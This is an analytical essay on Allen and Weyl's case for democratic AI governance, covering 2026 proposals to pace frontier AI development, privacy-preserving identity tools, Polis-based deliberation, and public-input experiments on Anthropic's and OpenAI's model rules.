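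In a speech in Paris in early 2025, Allen rejected two rival views of technology, according to the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*. The first, "extreme corporate libertarianism", would let a talented few gather wealth and power without limits. The second, "effective altruism or synthetic technocracy", would pay people a basic income while companies kept control of the technology. Allen favoured a third option, plurality, because people need a productive role and a political voice as well as money.

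This is a good reason to want more than a safety net, but it does not answer either group's main claim about AI. Someone can support open release to weaken large companies, or fear extinction without wanting a society that lives on a basic income.

### Does slowing AI have to concentrate power?

The weakest step in the argument for the trade-off is the claim that slowing AI concentrates power. In 2026 people at the leading laboratories asked for ways to slow down, and their proposals let us examine this claim in detail.

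In July, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the letter later passed 1,300 signatures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow development later and were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

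Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why AI laboratories wanted government help. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone falls behind. Anthropic's experience suggests how little one company can do. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous abilities by only two to three days.

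Whether a slowdown concentrates power depends on which activity it slows. US officials had already delayed the release of some models before the letter appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Such delays can concentrate power, as Allen and Weyl would predict, because the developer may keep using a model that outsiders cannot. Limits on training, or on a laboratory's use of its own models for research, instead hold back the leaders first and give followers time to catch up.

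In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed limits on both rapid release and centralised control in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the leading companies, including Anthropic, would lose part of their advantage as a result.

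Delaying releases could also shrink democracies' lead in AI. If Chinese developers did not wait and nothing else changed, two or three delays of 60 to 90 days would erase the six-to-seven-month lead that the best closed models had in cyber tasks in October 2026. Allen and Weyl's objection is therefore stronger against repeated delays in one country than against a single short one. An international agreement would weaken the objection, but international cooperation is already splitting. Tech Policy Press reports that China and 28 other countries have founded their own World AI Cooperation Organization.

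Weyl's later remarks also weaken the objection. According to the Harvard Gazette, when asked in the 2025 talk whether East or West would win at AI, Weyl called the question mostly irrelevant and compared the contest to a race toward a wall, in which the driver who swerves wins. On that view, giving up the lead loses little, because the leader would only be the first to crash. The essay's concern about authoritarian states could still apply more narrowly, to falling behind in tools that help people work together.

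Amodei's critics raise the separate problem of who would write the rules. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative National Review, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

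Writers on the left had raised the same worry about Amodei's first essay in September, but they wanted more public regulation. Noah (2026) argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump was foolish to reject regulation, and that the public should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

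A company's motives do not determine what a rule does, so each proposal has to be judged separately. The waiting period mainly restrains the leading companies, which counts against the charge of capture. Willison reports that Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's output) while stating that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic's position supports the charge, because a crackdown would protect the leading companies by making it more expensive to catch up with them, whatever its security benefits.

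A government with the power to stop leading laboratories from training dangerous models could also use it to punish a company that displeases it or keep the strongest systems for itself. Allen told Gultasli that the United States must first reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights, because power now lies with people who are too close to technology companies. On that view, the safety of a law that slows AI development could depend on which government enforces it. But electoral reform takes years, and laboratories may be ready to train their next models within months.

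## The proposals: identity, shared media and public voice

Mobilization depends on working tools, and Allen and Weyl propose them in three areas: identity systems that check one fact about a person without exposing the rest, media that show where opposing groups agree, and new ways for the public to influence decisions, including decisions about AI. They see modern representative government as a compromise, adopted because citizens could deliberate in their own towns but a country of millions could not meet in one place. They think generative models could partly overcome this limit, because software can hold and summarize a very large number of conversations at once.

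### Identity

The US Social Security number is the kind of system that Allen and Weyl want to replace. The government intended it only for administering Social Security, as a compromise with Republicans who opposed a national identity number. It has since become the usual proof of identity in the US, though it is badly suited to that use. Officials issue it after little more checking than a birth certificate requires, and people can't keep the number secret while routinely giving it out. This makes it an easy target for generative models, which may soon be able to work out almost everyone's number.

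Technology companies and security agencies often identify people by their social ties, transactions and location instead. These details are harder to fake but reveal much more about a person. Allen and Weyl hope cryptography can identify people just as accurately without exposing this information. One of their tools is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement, such as that they are old enough to buy alcohol, without revealing the information behind it.

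A simplified scheme shows how this is possible. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a random-looking string and that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose a 30-year-old customer has to prove that she is at least 18.

1. The state picks a random secret for her and hashes it 30 times, feeding each result back into the function. It signs the final string and gives her both the secret and the signed string.
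2. She hashes the secret 12 times and sends the shop the result, together with the signed string.
3. The shop hashes her result 18 more times. Since 12 and 18 make 30, it arrives at the signed string and accepts the proof.

A 17-year-old cannot pass this test because the state hashed his secret only 17 times. He would need a string one step before the secret, which he could find only by running the function backwards. The shop does not learn the woman's age, because a string looks just as random after 12 hashes as after 40.

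Under the simplified scheme, two shops that compared records could still tell that they had served the same customer, because both would have the same signed string. A full zero-knowledge proof also prevents this. The customer's phone proves that it holds a document with a valid government signature and an early enough birth date, without showing the signature or the document.

For elections, it matters that such a proof does not show who is holding the phone and is only as accurate as the state record used to issue the document. An election also has to count each voter only once, which is harder when voters are anonymous. Designers can solve this by having each document produce one fixed code per election, so that a second vote would repeat the code.

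Allen and Weyl suggest secure multiparty computation for questions that involve several sets of records. It lets the holders compute a joint result without sharing their data. Three agencies could use it to add up their caseloads. Each agency splits its own figure into three random numbers that sum to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the other two agencies. Each then publishes the sum of the three numbers it holds, and these sums add up to the total caseload.

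Allen and Weyl expect technology to give every civil servant the skill of a brilliant intelligence analyst. They suggest that people may soon stop regarding some uses of personal data as intrusive, such as identifying someone or assessing their professional qualifications. Abdou Moussa El-Bermawy, who translated the essay into Arabic, calls this claim contentious in a note. He says it ignores the growing debate about how to stop AI systems from violating privacy and changing people's beliefs about the limits of privacy.

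El-Bermawy is right if Allen and Weyl mean that people will get used to being analyzed, because a loss of privacy is still a loss when nobody objects. Their claim is easier to defend if they mean that cryptography will keep the data hidden from the analyst. But a zero-knowledge proof limits only what each answer reveals, so the law would have to limit how many questions an official may ask. Sixteen yes-or-no questions about whether someone was born before a certain date are enough to identify any birth date within a century.

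Estonia, the essay's main model, relies on law in this way. A single login, similar to "Sign in with Google", gives access to all public services online and also works with private services. Service providers with the necessary permissions can use government data, and they face legal penalties for misusing it. Allen and Weyl credit the system with protecting Estonia against adversaries such as Russia without making services less efficient. They also point to India Stack, a comparable system better suited to developing countries, and to MOSIP, an open-source identity platform that they present as India Stack's international version.

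Estonia is good evidence that a democracy can run its services on one digital identity, but weaker evidence for zero-knowledge proofs, because the protections Allen and Weyl describe there include permissions and penalties, which a future government could weaken. A single login also creates the kind of chokepoint they fear in AI, since whoever controls it could shut a person out of public and private services at once.

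### Finding agreement across groups

Allen and Weyl partly blame online polarization on social media platforms' pursuit of advertising revenue. They propose media that keep a variety of views visible and help people cooperate despite their differences. Their main example is vTaiwan, a process that Taiwan's government and civil society groups used to discuss disputed policies. It relied on Polis, an open-source program for collecting and mapping opinions.

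Participants in Polis write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. They cannot reply to one another, which makes it harder to drag a discussion off topic. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the program turns these votes into opinion groups. It records each agreement as +1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes and fills in each remaining missing vote with the statement's average. It then reduces this table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly. The program doesn't analyze the text of the statements, so it works in any language.

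Polis finds common ground by estimating how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplying the estimates. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that each estimate is (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2). The added numbers set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and stop a few early votes from counting too much.

Suppose that 100 people vote on two statements and that Polis has divided them into groups of 80 and 20:

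| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 | 2 | 78 | 77/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Statement B | 56 | 14 | 70 | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but statement B scores more than three times as high under the formula because about 70% of each group supports it. A small group therefore has something close to a veto.

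The result depends heavily on where the program draws the groups, as the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. If the same 100 people were split into two groups of 50, with each statement's supporters spread evenly between them, statement A would score 0.59 and statement B 0.48, reversing their order without changing any votes. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 with two large groups and 0.17 with five, so scores from different discussions are not comparable.

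The best-known use of Polis was vTaiwan's 2015 discussion of whether Uber should be allowed to operate in Taiwan. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements, and the program dropped people who had voted too little, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants. These participants formed two groups, one that favored Uber and one that opposed it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both wanted fair rules, safety and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. People who opposed Uber rejected the statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, but accepted that taxi service could improve.

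A poll with fixed questions could easily have missed these distinctions, as Small and colleagues argue. Liability insurance was also specific enough for a legislator to act on. "Fair regulation" was less useful because each side could support the phrase and mean something different by it. The discussion doesn't show how Taiwan as a whole felt, since the organizers recruited participants through interest groups and Facebook posts. Small and colleagues, most of whom worked on Polis, admit that it relies on benevolent moderators and that even light moderation can introduce bias.

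Generative AI makes fake participants a greater danger. Allen and Weyl concede that current systems assume good faith, which is unlikely to last. If 20 automated accounts voted alike and Polis treated them as a group, they could sink any proposal, as the group of 20 sinks statement A. Shared media of this kind therefore need the identity checks that Allen and Weyl propose, or some other way to keep out duplicate accounts.

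Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, applies a similar idea to individual posts. Contributors write notes that correct a post or add context, and X highlights those that people with differing views rate as helpful. This keeps out many partisan notes, but it can also keep out a correct note that one side rejects. Agreement across groups is a better guide to what people can accept together than to what is true. Democracy needs both, and Allen and Weyl give great weight to shared facts in their account of collapse.

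Allen and Weyl acknowledge that these systems are immature. They attribute the systems' popularity largely to X's wish to calm public anger, and to the Taiwanese government and its popular digital minister, Audrey Tang. They want governments to support such digital spaces the way they support parks and libraries.

### The public's constitution for Claude

The third proposal would give the public a say in how AI companies train their models. Anthropic had tried this in 2023. Its Claude models learned partly from a "constitution", a list of principles that the company had written, and it used Polis to test what would happen if members of the public wrote the list instead.

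*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had at least some familiarity with generative AI. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers selected the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

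The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and performed about equally well in mathematics and language. The two models reflected the opinions of liberals and conservatives in similar proportions. But the public's model matched the opinions of every political group less well, by two to three percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give opinions. This may be what the participants asked for, since people who want an impartial assistant do not necessarily want one that shares their views. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

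*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. Polis found two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying its estimated support in one group by its estimated support in the other. The lowest score that earned a place in the constitution was 0.723, so every statement included had estimated support of at least 72% in both groups. The larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one, but a minority too small or scattered to form its own group had no such protection.

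Allen and Weyl write that the experiment greatly reduced Claude's bias against people with disabilities. But the controlled comparison was between two research models, not two versions of the released product. Huang and colleagues also tested Claude Instant 1.2, which was then on sale, and found that the public's model was less biased than it on six of the nine dimensions. They used this second comparison mainly to check their training, because the commercial model had other features that could affect the result.

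Little of the public's constitution reached Anthropic's customers. Anthropic added one principle from the research, encouraging respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. It has since replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behavior it wants. Anthropic sought feedback on this document from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but its announcement mentions no public vote.

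### From Democratic Inputs to the Model Spec

OpenAI launched a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI in May 2023 to fund experiments in public decision-making. Allen and Weyl mention projects that used language models to help collect people's values, and others that used voting methods such as quadratic voting, which measures how much people care as well as what they prefer. In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and the credits needed for votes on one issue equal the square of the number of votes. One vote takes one credit and three votes take nine, so people use many credits only on what matters most to them.

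The program led to a permanent team. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment group to collect public input and "encode" it into products. The team came to focus on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In an earlier update to the Spec, OpenAI reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future.

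OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger exercise, again with about 1,000 people, living in 19 countries. Participants, who did not read the Spec, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

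The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, as OpenAI points out, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Participants also judged single answers rather than wider effects, such as the same permissive rule helping someone manipulate voters on a large scale.

OpenAI's staff decided how to act on the findings, adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Proposals to change higher-level rules were less likely to succeed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in such methods to help keep people in control of how AI behaves.

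In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which means that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. A model could therefore respect every user's choices while users as a group had no power over the rules.

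### Can legitimacy come before power?

The main objection to these experiments is that companies choose the questions and may ignore the answers. For example, moderators of Anthropic's exercise removed the statement that an AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot could not do so. That was reasonable in 2023, but a model that can send emails could report a crime. Whether it should is now a question for the public, and a company has its own interests in the answer.

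Allen and Weyl expect people in power to defend existing institutions, so they look for change at the margins. John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that new technology creates new publics, groups with shared concerns that inherited institutions are not suited to. Such a public may stay disorganized for a long time while officials of the old order keep their power, which is why political change has so often required revolution. Hannah Arendt argued in *On Revolution* (1963) that the American Revolution went differently from the French one because the colonists had already practiced local democracy, which people accepted as legitimate before it held national power. Drawing on both, Allen and Weyl conclude that democratic experiments outside government can prepare a new public to take over formal power when older institutions decay.

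Allen and Weyl think AI laboratories are a natural place to start, because democratic institutions are most at risk there. They also think organizations such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not driven simply by profit and care about being seen as legitimate. This gives the companies a reason to consult the public, but not to do what the public wants when that would be expensive.

Arendt's example fits the companies' experiments badly. Colonial assemblies and town meetings gathered repeatedly, set their own agendas and made decisions that their members had to follow. The participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI studies were strangers whom a company recruited once. They could not call another meeting or overrule the company, so they had little chance to become an organized public in Dewey's sense.

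vTaiwan supports Arendt's argument better. Volunteers from a civic technology group called g0v helped to build it after the Sunflower Movement, a wave of protest in 2014, and Polis later became part of Join, a successor platform to which half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed, according to Small and colleagues. A practice that began partly outside government did gain a place within it. But it had an ally in Tang, and a legislature that could turn its conclusions into law. Companies could come closer to this if they gave a standing public body the right to set questions, and promised either to adopt its recommendations or to publish reasons for refusing.

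Allen and Weyl expect models to become "interactive advisers" that talk with large numbers of people and report their concerns to decision-makers. Such a model might identify groups of like-minded citizens who live far apart, but it is unclear how to weigh their claims against those of an electoral district. Allen and Weyl also leave open whether governments should continually revise policies in response, how many people would have to take part, and whether models might represent ecosystems, as in the philosopher Bruno Latour's idea of a "parliament of things." Better technology would not remove the main objection, because a company or official who controlled the adviser could influence both the questions and the summary of the answers.

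### Allen's 2026 program

Allen still supports tools like these. In the 2026 interview with Gultasli, Allen praised Polis and vTaiwan for letting people speak in their own words and making them more visible to one another. Allen also proposed judging new technology by whether it strengthens or weakens human judgment. But most of Allen's recommendations now concern law and formal institutions.

Allen wants a new era of antitrust action, like the one that broke up American monopolies in the early twentieth century, and welcomes Europe's efforts to build up its own technology companies. She compares today's largest firms to the East India Company, which Britain allowed to grow beyond the government's control. She expects a hard struggle but thinks nation-states can win it. Breaking up a company would reduce its owners' power, but it would not by itself give the public a say in how the resulting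 smaller companies trained their models.

Allen also calls for a bill of rights against the powers of AI. Rights such as freedom of association and protection from searches without a warrant already apply, but Allen wants legal scholars to spell out what these rights require when AI makes surveillance easy. Allen's model is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A bill of rights would help to fill the gap that zero-knowledge proofs leave, because a right can limit which questions an official may ask.

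Allen has since insisted that electoral and anti-corruption reform come before technology rules in the United States. This is a change of emphasis from the essay, which placed more hope in experiments outside formal politics. The two approaches are compatible if tools like Polis help citizens organize for reform.

Allen cites Europe's GDPR and AI Act as evidence that democracies can regulate technology, and concludes that America's failure to do so is political and need not be permanent. European laws can control what American companies do in Europe, but the power to break those companies up lies mainly with the US institutions that Allen believes the companies have captured.
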